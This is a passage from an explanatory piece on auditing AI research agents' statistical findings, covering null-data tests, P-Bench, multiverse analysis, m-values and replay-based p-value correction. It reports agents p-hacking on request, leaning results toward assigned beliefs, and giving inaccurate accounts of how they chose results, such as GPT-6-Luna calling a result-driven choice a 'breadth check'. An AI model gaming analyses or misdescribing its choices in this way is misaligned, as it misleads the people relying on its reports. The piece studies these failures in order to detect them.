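The mortgage and schools questions had similar averages on the real data, and only the overlap distinguishes them. This result depends on the threshold, since the schools question would also have passed at 0.3. For eight datasets, five to ten runs were usually enough to give the same classification as all 100. The schools question needed more than 50 runs, and the mortgage question needed nearly all 100. A checker with a small budget could start with ten runs and add more if the average is close to 50.

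The type of small change, such as a leading question or an odd variable name, explained less than 6 percent of the variation in answers for every dataset. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the agent's ordinary randomness and choices.

### Why an agent finds effects in noise

Rewolinski and colleagues read the reports in which the agent had answered yes on shuffled data, and found two main causes. One was that the agent misread its own statistics. In the shuffled data on extramarital affairs, 25.7 percent of people without children and 24.7 percent of those with children had had an affair. The p-value for this difference was 0.78, or 0.87 after adjustment for other variables. The agent reported both p-values correctly, but concluded that having children was associated with fewer affairs and gave an answer of 80 out of 100. The agent had not searched for a significant result, and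 correcting for multiple tests would not have prevented the error. A reader can catch it by comparing the p-values with the conclusion.

The other cause was selective emphasis. On shuffled data about how efficiently chimpanzees crack nuts, the agent tested the effects of age, sex and help from another chimpanzee. One model gave a p-value of 0.012 for sex, but the other two factors were not significant. A second model showed no significant effects, yet the agent answered with a weak yes.

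A model's estimate of how stable a conclusion is does not replace these checks. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 slightly different repetitions would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual results at 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data.

The researchers also planted signals of known strength. They took the part of an outcome that a regression could predict and added random noise to it. If the signal is to explain a share s of the outcome's variance, the noise needs

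noise variance = signal variance × (1 − s) / s

A signal with a variance of 4 explains 10 percent of the total variance when the noise has a variance of 36, and 1 percent when the noise has a variance of 396. With no signal, every dataset failed both checks. As the signal grew, the agent's answers generally moved towards yes. They correctly moved towards no on two questions that asked about an effect in the opposite direction to the one in the data.

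A planted signal can also set a minimum size for an effect. For example, a school district might hire teachers only if smaller classes explain more than a trivial share of test results. When the researchers compared the real data with data that had a 1 percent signal, instead of with pure noise, the mortgage question no longer passed, and neither did a question about whether referees give more red cards to soccer players with darker skin. In a large dataset, an effect too small to matter often produces a significant result and a yes answer.

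Shuffling every column also breaks the links among the background variables. Age is no longer correlated with years of marriage, for example, so the null data may look unlike anything the agent would meet in practice. Shuffling only the treatment is usually more realistic. An agent that makes the same confounding error in every run would still pass both checks, because the effect it reports would be stable across runs and would disappear in the shuffled data.

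### Choosing the wrong test

An agent can also get a wrong answer from a single test, as GPT-5.4 did when it fitted a linear regression to tumour data with a few extreme values. That example comes from P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks that measures how often this happens. Miao and colleagues took the tasks from published economics and biology studies and from biostatistics teaching materials. Each task gives a hypothesis and a dataset, so the agent has no outcome to search for. It must choose a test, run it and report a p-value and a conclusion.

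The hard tasks, a little over half, need more specialized methods, such as models of survival time, or contain planted problems in the data. The first score counts conclusions that match the reference analysis at the 5 percent level. The strict score also requires the agent's p-value to be close to the reference p-value. If the reference is 0.04, for example, the agent's has to fall between about 0.011 and 0.05.

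| Percent correct in a single run | Easy, conclusion | Easy, strict | Hard, conclusion | Hard, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93 | 65 | 58 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71 | 54 | 47 | 26 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 79 | 41 | 52 | 24 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87 | 64 | 66 | 33 |

Each conclusion is either "reject" or "fail to reject", so random guessing would be right about half the time. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.4 was right only slightly more often than that, and nearly half of its correct conclusions came with a p-value far from the reference value.

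Current models are probably much better at choosing a test. When Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol review GPT-6-Luna's analyses of the New Jersey data, it found no major methodological errors in 98.5 percent of them. But this was one familiar dataset with a suggested design, and the reviewer was also a model.

Fisher-R1 is a small open model that Miao and colleagues trained to choose statistical tests well. They wrote programs to simulate 8,642 tasks, so they could calculate the correct p-value for each one. The model first learned from worked examples by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then practised on its own and received a reward that depended mostly on how close its p-value was to the correct one. Miao and colleagues measured closeness in z-scores (the number of standard errors from zero), because the difference between p-values of 0.1 and 0.0000000001 matters far more than the difference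 between 0.5 and 0.6, though both are about 0.1. If the correct p-value was 0.01 and the model reported 0.05, it received about 54 percent of this part of the reward.

The simulated tasks included cases in which a poor choice of test hides a real difference. In one, two groups of servers had very uneven response times. A rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.018, while the more familiar t-test gave 0.071 and would have missed the difference. An unsuitable test can therefore lead to more missed findings as well as more false ones.

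Training changed the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model as follows (one run on each of the 425 tasks):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by the strict score | 124 | 212 |
| Failed to complete the analysis | 185 | 36 |
| Chose the wrong method | 50 | 29 |

Most of the improvement came from more runs completing the analysis. Among the runs that did complete it, the share with a wrong method also fell, from 50 of 240 (21 percent) to 29 of 389 (7 percent). The trained model still had trouble with messy data, which accounted for 65 of its 213 remaining errors. It met the strict standard on only 23 percent of the tasks with planted data problems, up from 12 percent.

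P-Bench's reference answers are analyses that experts published or taught, so a high score means the agent agrees with those experts, not that the effect is real. An agent that chose a different but defensible test could get a different p-value and be marked wrong. P-Bench also covers only one hypothesis at a time. An agent could score perfectly on it and still report a false finding as its main result in nearly every null dataset when free to choose among 18 outcomes, so a checker also needs to test the agent on null datasets where it has that choice.

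## Comparing the reported result with other defensible analyses

An error rate measured on null data describes the agent in general, but a checker also has to judge the particular result in the report. One way is to run the other analyses that a careful person could have chosen and compare their results with the reported one. Statisticians call the set of all defensible analyses for one question and one dataset, with their results, a multiverse. If the reported result is near either end of the range of results, the checker should find out why the agent chose that analysis.

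### Building a multiverse

The estimand has to stay fixed, because analyses of different quantities can disagree without any of them being wrong. The checker then lists the choices an analyst has to make and the reasonable options for each. For the New Jersey minimum-wage study, a short list could be:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Restaurants | All with employment data; only those that also have wage data |
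| Temporarily closed restaurants | Leave out; count as zero workers |
| A part-time worker counts as | 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 of a full-time worker |
| Adjustment | None; chain and ownership |

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 specifications. The checker then drops the combinations that make no sense. A temporarily closed restaurant has no current wage to report, so the checker can't restrict the sample to restaurants with wage data and also count the closed ones as zero. That removes six and leaves 18. No specification should adjust for wages after the raise, because the raise changed those wages.

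The checker runs all 18 specifications and plots the estimates from lowest to highest in a chart called a specification curve. Rows of marks under the curve show which options each specification used, so a reader can see whether, for example, all the low estimates come from specifications that count closed restaurants as zero. The checker notes the median, the share of estimates on each side of zero, and the rank of the reported result.

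A multiverse grows quickly as analytic choices are added. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) study a question about the efficiency of a futures market. Their analysis involves seven choices, which produce 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,440 specifications. The checker should list the options for each choice before seeing any results, since someone who has seen them could easily pick options that make the reported result look typical.

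### The best of 1,000 analyses when nothing is there

A multiverse also shows that one low p-value can be weak evidence of an effect. *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for research on p-hacking, includes simulated data on a policy whose true effect is zero. The package counts 25,920 defensible specifications and plots 1,000 of them. The lowest p-value is 0.001.

To find out what that p-value is worth, the program repeats the whole search on 200 new datasets with no effect and records the best p-value from each:

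search-adjusted p-value = (1 + null datasets with a best p-value at least as small) / (1 + null datasets)

The published answer is 0.637, which is what the formula gives if 127 of the 200 searches produced a result at least as strong (128/201). So a search like this would turn up a p-value of 0.001 or lower about 64 percent of the time even if there were no real effect.

The preregistered analysis of the same data had a p-value of 0.62. Changing three choices made the result significant: the definition of the outcome, the fixed effects, and how the model groups observations to calculate standard errors. Of the significant results among the 1,000 plotted specifications, 60 percent used a standard error formula that doesn't account for the similarity between repeated observations of the same unit. Many economists would reject that formula for such data, so excluding it from the list of acceptable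 specifications would have prevented most of these false positives.

### When many people analyze the same data

Researchers have also built multiverses by giving the same data to many teams. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

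Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked whether more immigration reduces public support for social programmes. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and that only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in these conclusions, so teams with similar results could draw different conclusions. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) notes that the teams' observable characteristics explained only about 4 percent of the variation in results.

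The original study found little connection between a team's prior beliefs and its results, but Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed the data and found one. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report that it raises support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to report that it lowers support. For each additional percentage point of immigrants in the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by 2.8 percentage points on average.

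### Many agents, one dataset

A study with dozens of human teams can take years, but a checker can run dozens of agents in an afternoon. Bertran and colleagues gave agents three datasets: the soccer data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and an American survey on television news and political views. They fixed the estimand for each and varied the model (two Claude and two Qwen models, all now old) and the persona in the prompt. They used five personas: one that was neutral, one that described the hypothesis as plausible, one that described it as implausible, one with a request to look for supporting analyses within normal practice, and one that openly encouraged p-hacking.

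A model auditor removed invalid analyses, leaving 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. Their results still varied widely, and on the television question they differed even in the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical persona and the one that encouraged p-hacking by 34 percentage points for the television data and 66 points for the programming trial. Most of this difference came from the instruction to search, while merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The choice of model mattered a lot for the soccer data and the programming trial but less for the television data.

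Gao and Xiao found that agents running the same model tended to choose the same methods. They asked 150 Claude Code agents six questions about trading in a large American investment fund from 2015 to 2024. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the agents running Sonnet 4.6 used the correlation between successive returns, while every agent running Opus 4.6 compared the variance of returns over different time spans. Running only one of the models many times would therefore have shown much less disagreement than running both did.

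Some of the disagreement arose because the agents interpreted the question differently. They were asked whether trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew by about 6 percent a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it fell by nearly 5 percent a year. Both results can be right because the price of a share rose. A multiverse analysis can't settle this kind of disagreement, but a precise estimand would have prevented it.

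Agents can also show how much the choices missing from a written method affect the result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team that had analyzed the soccer data, and let them make the choices it left out. Their estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the undocumented choices had little effect. A checker can run the same test by giving agents the methods section of a research agent's report. If the estimates varied widely, the section would be missing something important.

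### Giving agents opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a belief alone could change an agent's findings. They used four questions:

- whether immigration affects support for welfare
- whether coffee affects health
- whether social media affects teenagers' mental health
- whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index

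Each question had two short personas with opposing beliefs, and both were told to analyze the data rigorously. Twenty agents were assigned to each persona, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten specifications and could see the earlier results. At the end, it chose one of the 100 specifications to report.

On all four questions, the agents' reported results leaned towards the belief they were assigned. On immigration, the average gap between the two groups of agents was 2.0 percentage points, or 72 percent of the human gap before rounding. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, a gap of 0.8 points remained, so part of the difference came from the agents' choices rather than any pattern in the data. These figures cover only the 137 of 160 reports that passed a methodological review.

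According to the logs, the two groups got nearly the same results in the first round, and the gap arose as they explored further. One pair of agents saw almost identical negative estimates from a simple regression. The agent with the anti-immigration persona took them as evidence. The other suspected confounding between countries and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. Both responses are defensible, but the agents questioned a result only when they had a reason to dislike it.

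Agents with the pro-immigration persona also used measures of new arrivals more often, which tended to give positive estimates, and the total number of immigrants less often, which tended to give negative ones. The choice of which analysis to report widened the gap further, because the reported analysis was closer to the agent's assigned belief than the average of its last round. A checker who compared the final report only with that agent's own 100 specifications would catch the bias in this choice but miss much of the bias in which specifications the agent tried.

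### The m-value

Miao, Pritchard and Zou propose a number for how unusual a reported result is. The m-value is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result, share at or above it)

The factor of 2 allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value. Unlike a p-value, which concerns hypothetical new data analyzed the same way, an m-value concerns hypothetical new analyses of the same data.

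To estimate it for the immigration question, they ran 20 agents with each of the two opposing personas and 20 with no stated belief. The runs cost about $100. The agents logged about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed review, and 71 percent of the estimates that passed were negative. The middle 95 percent of z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses could find a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95 percent of effect estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's 95 percent confidence interval.

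One human analysis in the Breznau data had a z-statistic of −12.2, far beyond any usual threshold for significance. Its m-value was 0.03, which means that only about 66 of the 4,392 agent analyses were at least as negative:

m = 2 × 66 / 4,392 = 0.03

If the reported analysis is right, the result is extremely unlikely to be sampling noise, but few other analyses support such a strong conclusion. The 4,392 analyses came from only 60 runs, and analyses from the same run resemble each other, so estimating the uncertainty in an m-value requires resampling whole runs.

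If people reported typical analyses, 5 percent of their m-values would be below 0.05. Among 897 analyses from 42 human teams, 13.5 percent had m-values below 0.05. The share rose to 40 percent among the teams' statistically significant analyses, compared with 16.7 percent among the agents' own significant analyses. Miao, Pritchard and Zou consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. That is plausible, but about 20 percent of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried, and a result can also be extreme because the comparison doesn't include its method.

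A claim with a low m-value may still be true, because the unusual analysis may be the only one that deals properly with confounding. Results selected for their significance can also have high m-values. For example, Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for an immigration result that the agent had favoured because it was significant.

### The effect of beliefs disappears in newer models

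Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment in November 2026 with the same prompts and three models. The last column subtracts the average z-statistic of the pro-immigration agents from that of the anti-immigration agents, so a negative number means that the results followed the beliefs:

| Model | Anti-immigration agents reporting a significant negative effect | Pro-immigration agents reporting a significant positive effect | Gap in average z-statistic |
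|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | None | +0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | None | None | +0.2 |

The original finding appeared again with the original model but not with the two newer ones. The first paper reports a gap of −5.7 in its text, but Gunsilius and colleagues measured −4.2 from its chart, which is close to their own result. They also found that the published data file assigned some respondents to the wrong country and put the wrong survey questions in some columns. These errors probably don't explain why the newer models differed, because Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar gap on the faulty file (−3.8) and the corrected one.

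The rerun covered only one of the four questions, so it doesn't show whether the newer models would also ignore a belief about coffee or gut bacteria. GPT-6-Luna's results on null datasets showed that resisting a belief is different from resisting a search for significance.

The change affects the m-value too. The method uses opposing personas to steer agents toward different parts of the multiverse. If the personas don't affect newer models, the same 60 runs may cover fewer analyses, and an ordinary result could look extreme. When Miao, Pritchard and Zou rebuilt their comparison with GPT-5.4, 93 percent of the classifications at 0.05 matched those from the first comparison, but GPT-5.4 is also from an earlier generation.

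### When the verdict changes and the estimates don't

An agent can change the conclusion without changing its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Each agent did 20 runs with a neutral prompt and 20 with a prompt that asked it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support.

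| Percent | Neutral request | Asked for matching results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: estimates significantly negative | 18.7 | 26.0 |
| Claude Code: runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 10 | 90 |
| Codex: estimates significantly negative | 23.4 | 24.7 |
| Codex: runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 15 | 25 |

Under the second request, Claude Code declared support in 18 of its 20 runs, although just 26.0 percent of its estimates showed a significant negative effect, up from 18.7 percent. With only 20 runs, that rise could be chance or a small real shift, but it is far too small to explain the change in verdicts.

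Claude Code mostly did this by leaving out the rule that connects estimates to a conclusion. With the neutral request, it quoted a rule from its own plan in half of its conclusions, such as requiring at least four of six outcomes to be significantly negative. With the other request, it did so in only two of the 20. In one run, the main test was not significant, so Claude Code switched to counting how many estimates were in the right direction.

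Neither a specification curve nor an m-value calculated from the estimate would reveal this problem. The checker should settle the rule for the verdict at the same time as the analysis, then apply it to the agent's numbers without reading the agent's conclusion. If the checker's verdict differs from the agent's, the agent has to explain why.

The same study gave both agents an anti-immigration belief without asking for results that matched it. Their average estimates barely moved, and their verdicts changed by no more than chance would explain. This result, the November rerun, and the modest effect of belief in Bertran and colleagues' experiment suggest that a checker should worry more about the instructions in a prompt than about the opinions in it.

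### Do agents explore fewer analyses than people?

Huang, Menkveld and Yu compared 158 runs of GPT-5.2 with 164 human teams that had tested the same six hypotheses about futures trading. The agents' estimates varied less than the human teams' on most of the hypotheses. For the share of trading done by clients, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 0.1 percentage points a year, compared with 1.2 for the human teams. The agents rarely removed outliers or left out the opening and closing of the market, and they almost never used daily data, though the human teams often did. The agents' typical answers also differed from the human ones on the more complex hypotheses.

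These agents saw only a description of the data when they wrote their code, which may have encouraged standard methods. But Gao and Xiao's agents could explore freely, and all 150 still estimated change with a straight-line trend. None used period-to-period percentage changes, which are a common human choice.

Alizadeh and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In 20 runs, Claude Code produced 1,058 usable estimates, about three times as many as 20 human teams, and Codex produced about as many as the teams. But counting estimates can exaggerate variety, because an agent can repeat nearly the same analysis many times. When the researchers measured how many choices two analyses shared, Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as the human teams' and Codex's were clearly less varied. Both agents also tried fewer combinations of countries than people did. The safest reading is that agents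 can run many analyses and still omit options that people commonly use.

A narrower set of analyses isn't always worse. Donovan (2026), who discussed the futures study at a conference, pointed out that the study measures agreement with human practice, not accuracy. For example, agents avoid percentage changes, which can mislead when averaged. If trading falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100, the changes are −50 and +100 percent, which average +25 percent even though trading is back where it started.

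### Which analyses belong in the comparison?

The main objection to the m-value is that it depends on who decides which analyses are defensible. For example, the human result has an m-value of 0.03, based on 4,392 analyses, 66 of them extreme. If a stricter reviewer kept only 2,000 analyses, including all 66 extreme ones, the m-value would rise to 2 × 66 / 2,000, or 0.066. The claim would no longer count as extreme at the 0.05 level, even though the data and the reported analysis were the same.

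The comparison also depends on how the analyses are weighted. An analysis that agents try 18 times counts 18 times, even if they repeat it only because the underlying model tends to favor it. If agents search for extreme results, those results enter the comparison and make a p-hacked claim look more ordinary. Miao, Pritchard and Zou accept that an m-value has meaning only relative to a declared set of analyses, so anyone who reports one should also publish the models, prompts and review rules that produced it.

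This is a good reason not to treat 0.05 as a pass mark, but the comparison is still useful. A checker can write a strict and a generous list of admissible analyses in advance and report the m-value for both. If the values are 0.40 and 0.55, the dispute over which analyses to admit hardly matters. If they are 0.01 and 0.30, the claim depends on the disputed analyses, and the checker can ask a specialist about those. Using models from different companies and adding options from published human studies also make it less likely that one model's tendencies determine the result.

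Agreement among agents is harder to interpret, because they may share a mistake. Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five highest-rated reports and let them revise their own. Within the measures on which agents converged, the spread of estimates fell by 80 to 99 percent. Of the 87 agents that had measured market efficiency by correlation, 62 switched to the method in the top reports. Written criticism from other agents had left the spread almost unchanged, so the agents were probably imitating the examples more than correcting errors. A checker should keep agents from seeing each other's work if their agreement is to count as evidence.

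Even fully independent agents can all be wrong if every analysis rests on the same false assumption. All 18 specifications for New Jersey assume parallel trends. If a local boom had added two workers to each low-wage New Jersey restaurant and none elsewhere, nearly every estimate in the multiverse would be too high by about the same amount, and the reported result would still look typical.

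## Correcting a p-value by rerunning the agent

A multiverse can show that a reported result is unusual, but not how far the agent's search has distorted the p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues developed a way to estimate this distortion by resetting the agent and giving it slightly different data, which is impossible with an economist who has already seen the results. The p-value needs no correction if the agent picks the same analysis however the results turn out, but it has to rise if the agent picks that analysis mainly when the result looks strong.

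### How the agent's choice distorts a p-value

When there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but this holds only across all datasets. Readers see the p-value only for datasets where the agent chose that analysis, and those may not be typical.

In a simple example from the paper, an agent has two analyses, A and B, and there is no effect for A to find. The agent chooses A with probability 1 − p, where p is A's own p-value. So it chooses A 99 percent of the time when p is 0.01, but only 10 percent of the time when p is 0.90. Over all datasets, it chooses A half the time. The datasets in which it chooses A and p is also below 0.05 make up this share of the total:

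0.05 − 0.05²/2 = 0.04875

Dividing by one half gives 0.0975, so a test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent gives a false positive in 9.75 percent of the reports that use A, even though the code for A is correct.

This equals the chance of at least one false positive in two independent tests. An agent that ran both tests and reported the smaller p-value would choose A with this probability, because B's p-value is larger than p with probability 1 − p.

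The same calculation for any reported p-value u gives a corrected value of 2u − u². A reported 0.05 becomes 0.0975, and only reported values below about 0.025 stay under 0.05 after correction.

### The formula

That correction requires knowing how the agent chooses. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) gives the general correction for a known selection rule. For example, if a journal publishes only results with p-values below 0.05, every published result is significant even if no effect exists, and a published p-value of 0.04 should be corrected to 0.04/0.05, or 0.8.

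Nobody can write down the rule inside a language model, but the correction needs only three numbers:

- u is the reported p-value.
- a1 is the chance that the agent picks this analysis on favourable data, meaning data on which the analysis gives a p-value of u or lower.
- a0 is the chance that it picks the analysis on unfavourable data, where the p-value is above u.

If there is no effect, a share u of all datasets is favourable. The agent picks the analysis on favourable data in a share u·a1 of all datasets, and on unfavourable data in a share (1 − u)·a0. The corrected p-value is the favourable part of the total:

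corrected p-value = u·a1 / (u·a1 + (1 − u)·a0)

In the example with two analyses, u = 0.05 gives a1 = 0.975 and a0 = 0.475, and the formula returns 0.0975 again.

The selection multiplier is the corrected p-value divided by u. It is the agent's probability of choosing the analysis when the result looks favourable, divided by its overall probability of choosing it. If a1 and a0 are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays the same. If the agent never chooses the analysis when the result looks unfavourable, the corrected p-value is 1, however small the reported one was.

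### The procedure

1. The agent analyzes the full dataset and saves a script that runs only its chosen analysis. The p-value from this run is u.
2. The checker draws many random subsamples of the data without replacement, so no record appears twice in a subsample.
3. The checker runs the saved script on each subsample and sorts the subsamples into favourable and unfavourable ones.
4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, analyzes a number of subsamples from each group, once each. These runs are the replays.
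5. Each replay agent describes the model, null hypothesis, outcome, population and sample restrictions it used. Only then does it see the original agent's description and judge whether the two analyses match.
6. The shares of matches in the two groups are the estimates of a1 and a0, and the formula gives the corrected p-value.

The usual bootstrap draws records with replacement, so some restaurants would appear in the data more than once. A real survey would not have these duplicates, and an agent that noticed them might behave differently. The subsamples also need to be much smaller than the full dataset, because the full dataset contains whatever led the agent to its choice, and a small random subsample retains less of it.

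Step 3 takes almost no time, but step 4 is slow. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the saved script took to run. The checker can therefore sort thousands of subsamples before starting any replays. The checker can then use a small pilot to decide how to divide the replays between the two groups. Dividing them this way cut the number of replays needed by a factor of three to five in these experiments.

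The corrected p-value is an estimate because the number of replays is limited. Gunsilius and colleagues calculate a one-sided 95 percent upper bound for it, and in their replay test a result is significant only if that bound is below 0.05.

### The New Jersey restaurants

When asked for the most statistically compelling finding in the New Jersey data, GPT-6-Luna compared the change in full-time-equivalent employment, excluding managers, and adjusted for restaurant chain. It reported that the raise had increased employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252.

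Gunsilius and colleagues then replayed the agent on 3,000 subsamples of 150 restaurants. It chose the same analysis in 143 of 1,135 favourable subsamples (12.6 percent) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2 percent). The remaining 15 comparisons were too ambiguous to classify. The corrected p-value is

(0.0252 × 0.126) / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) = 0.0433

The selection multiplier is 1.72. The corrected p-value is still below 0.05, but its upper bound is 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails the replay test.

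The replays also show which of the agent's choices depended on the results. The agent was at least twice as likely to use a particular measure of employment when that measure gave the lowest p-value, and the same was true of adjusting for chain. But it still used its favourite measure 39 percent of the time when another would have given a lower p-value.

Three other models received the same task, and each chose its own analysis:

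| Model | Reported p-value | Same choice, favourable data | Same choice, unfavourable data | Corrected p-value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 0.051 | 0.058 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 0.041 | 0.042 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported the weakest p-value but had the strongest one after correction, because it made the same choice about 90 percent of the time in both groups. It might have been copying a remembered analysis, since it mentioned Card and Krueger's study in 18.7 percent of its sessions, but its multiplier was still only 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data.

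### Immigration and support for welfare

The second application used survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. In the prompt, an invented pro-immigration group asked for a brief on whether immigration erodes support for social programmes and wanted it to open with "the most compelling finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a result that went against the group's position. Where immigrants' share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123).

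According to the log, the agent ran the same regression on six outcomes, found negative estimates for all of them, and led with unemployment because "it has the clearest negative estimate". It had earlier described running the other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". A reader who trusted that description would have missed that the agent chose which outcome to lead with based on the results.

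The researchers replayed the agent on subsamples of 16 countries, keeping every respondent within each country. The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The multiplier is 2.42 and the corrected p-value is 0.0299. Its upper bound is also below 0.05, so the result passes the replay test. The same result looked ordinary by the m-value of Miao and colleagues.

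### Does the corrected test work?

One way to check the arithmetic is to give the agent a known rule. The researchers listed 108 regressions on the immigration data and named one in advance, which had a p-value of 0.026. They then told GPT-6-Luna how to choose what to report. In the full data, all three rules below lead to the named regression, so a reader would see the same result each time:

| Rule | Reported p-value | Corrected by replay | Exact correction |
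|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the named regression | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative of the 108 results | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 0.026 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

The last rule needs the largest correction because the agent almost never reports the named regression unless the result is significant. Picking the most negative of 108 results needs surprisingly little correction. The regressions are probably so similar that when one looks strong, many others do too, and any of them may be the most negative by a small margin.

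These exact values come from applying each rule to 20,000 subsamples. They confirm that a few hundred replays can estimate the correction for subsamples, but not that the same correction suits the full dataset. The better evidence comes from agents that choose freely on data with a known answer. The researchers corrected GPT-6-Luna's findings from the simulated employment trial and the three published studies with shuffled or invented treatments:

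| Percent significant | Agent's own p-value | Replay test | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98.0 | 5.1 | 5 (nominal) |
| Real data, no effect | 97.1 | 5.9 | 5 (nominal) |
| Simulated trial, effect of 6.2 points | 100 | 49.5 | 78.8 |
| Simulated trial, effect of 9.6 points | 100 | 87.9 | 99.0 |

The correction removes nearly all of the false positives. The error rates are imprecise because they come from five of 99 datasets and six of 102, and either result is also compatible with a true rate of 11 or 12 percent.

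The last two rows show that the replay test misses real effects. At the smaller effect, it finds only about half of them, compared with 79 percent for a test of the right outcome fixed in advance. Part of this gap comes from the 12 datasets in which the agent led with an outcome the programme had not changed. The published percentages imply that the replay test rejected the agent's finding in all 12.

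A holdout would do about as well as replay. A fixed test on half of the same data would have roughly 50 percent power for the smaller effect and 86 percent for the larger one. In practice, its power would be slightly lower because the agent would have only the other half to search for the right outcome. The main advantages of replay are therefore that the agent can search all the data and that a checker can apply the correction after the run.

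The corrected p-values were also very imprecise. In the simulated trial with no effect, the agent repeated its original choice in 10.1 percent of favourable subsamples and 0.31 percent of unfavourable ones. With 640 replays per dataset, the 95 percent interval for the corrected p-value had an average width of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median multiplier was 19, so a reported p-value of 0.01 would typically become about 0.19. An interval that wide can still show that the agent selected its result, but it gives little information about the exact strength of the evidence.

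### Why the agent's own correction is not enough

Agents often correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran, but a checker who relies on this correction instead of replaying the agent can get a very different p-value. For the New Jersey data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and applied the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay correction gave 0.053.

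The Holm correction is valid if the list of tests is fixed in advance and includes every test the agent might have reported. Here the list depended on the data. Across the replays, the number of tests that GPT-6.1-Sol counted ranged from 6 to 194, and at least a quarter of the replays ended in an analysis outside the original 26. A complete list would need all 129 analyses that the agent chose in at least one replay, and correcting for even 38 would raise the p-value to 1. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that the agent's list is too short for the correction to be valid, even though correcting for that list already makes the finding non-significant.

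Even with a complete list, a correction that holds on average over all choices can fall short when the choice is wrong. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a choice among several candidates, such as job programmes, of which only one had any effect. They picked the candidate with the best result and calculated a 90 percent interval for its effect with a Bonferroni correction. The interval contained the chosen candidate's true effect in 98 percent of all simulations, but in only 81 percent of those where chance had led to the wrong candidate.

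Neufeld and colleagues therefore want the error rate to hold for each analysis someone might select. They acknowledge that other statisticians accept a guarantee that holds only on average, and that the stricter standard can leave a test with almost no power. The stricter standard seems better suited to someone judging a single report, since errors in other reports don't cancel out errors in this one.

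Agents are also inconsistent about correcting p-values. In 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. After its own corrections, 30 of the 49 effects remained significant. With a correction based on how often the agent chose that analysis in new simulated data with no effect, 39 remained significant, including all of those 30. A checker with one real dataset doesn't have such simulated data, so fewer would probably remain significant with replay.

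### Older methods and the cost of replay

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades under the name selective inference. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) states the guiding principle that answers to selected questions should be wrong no more often than answers to questions fixed in advance. Researchers have derived exact corrections for simple selection rules, such as a standard algorithm that picks variables for a regression. But each new rule needs its own derivation, and Neufeld and colleagues warn that these methods do not suit informal, unrecorded exploration.

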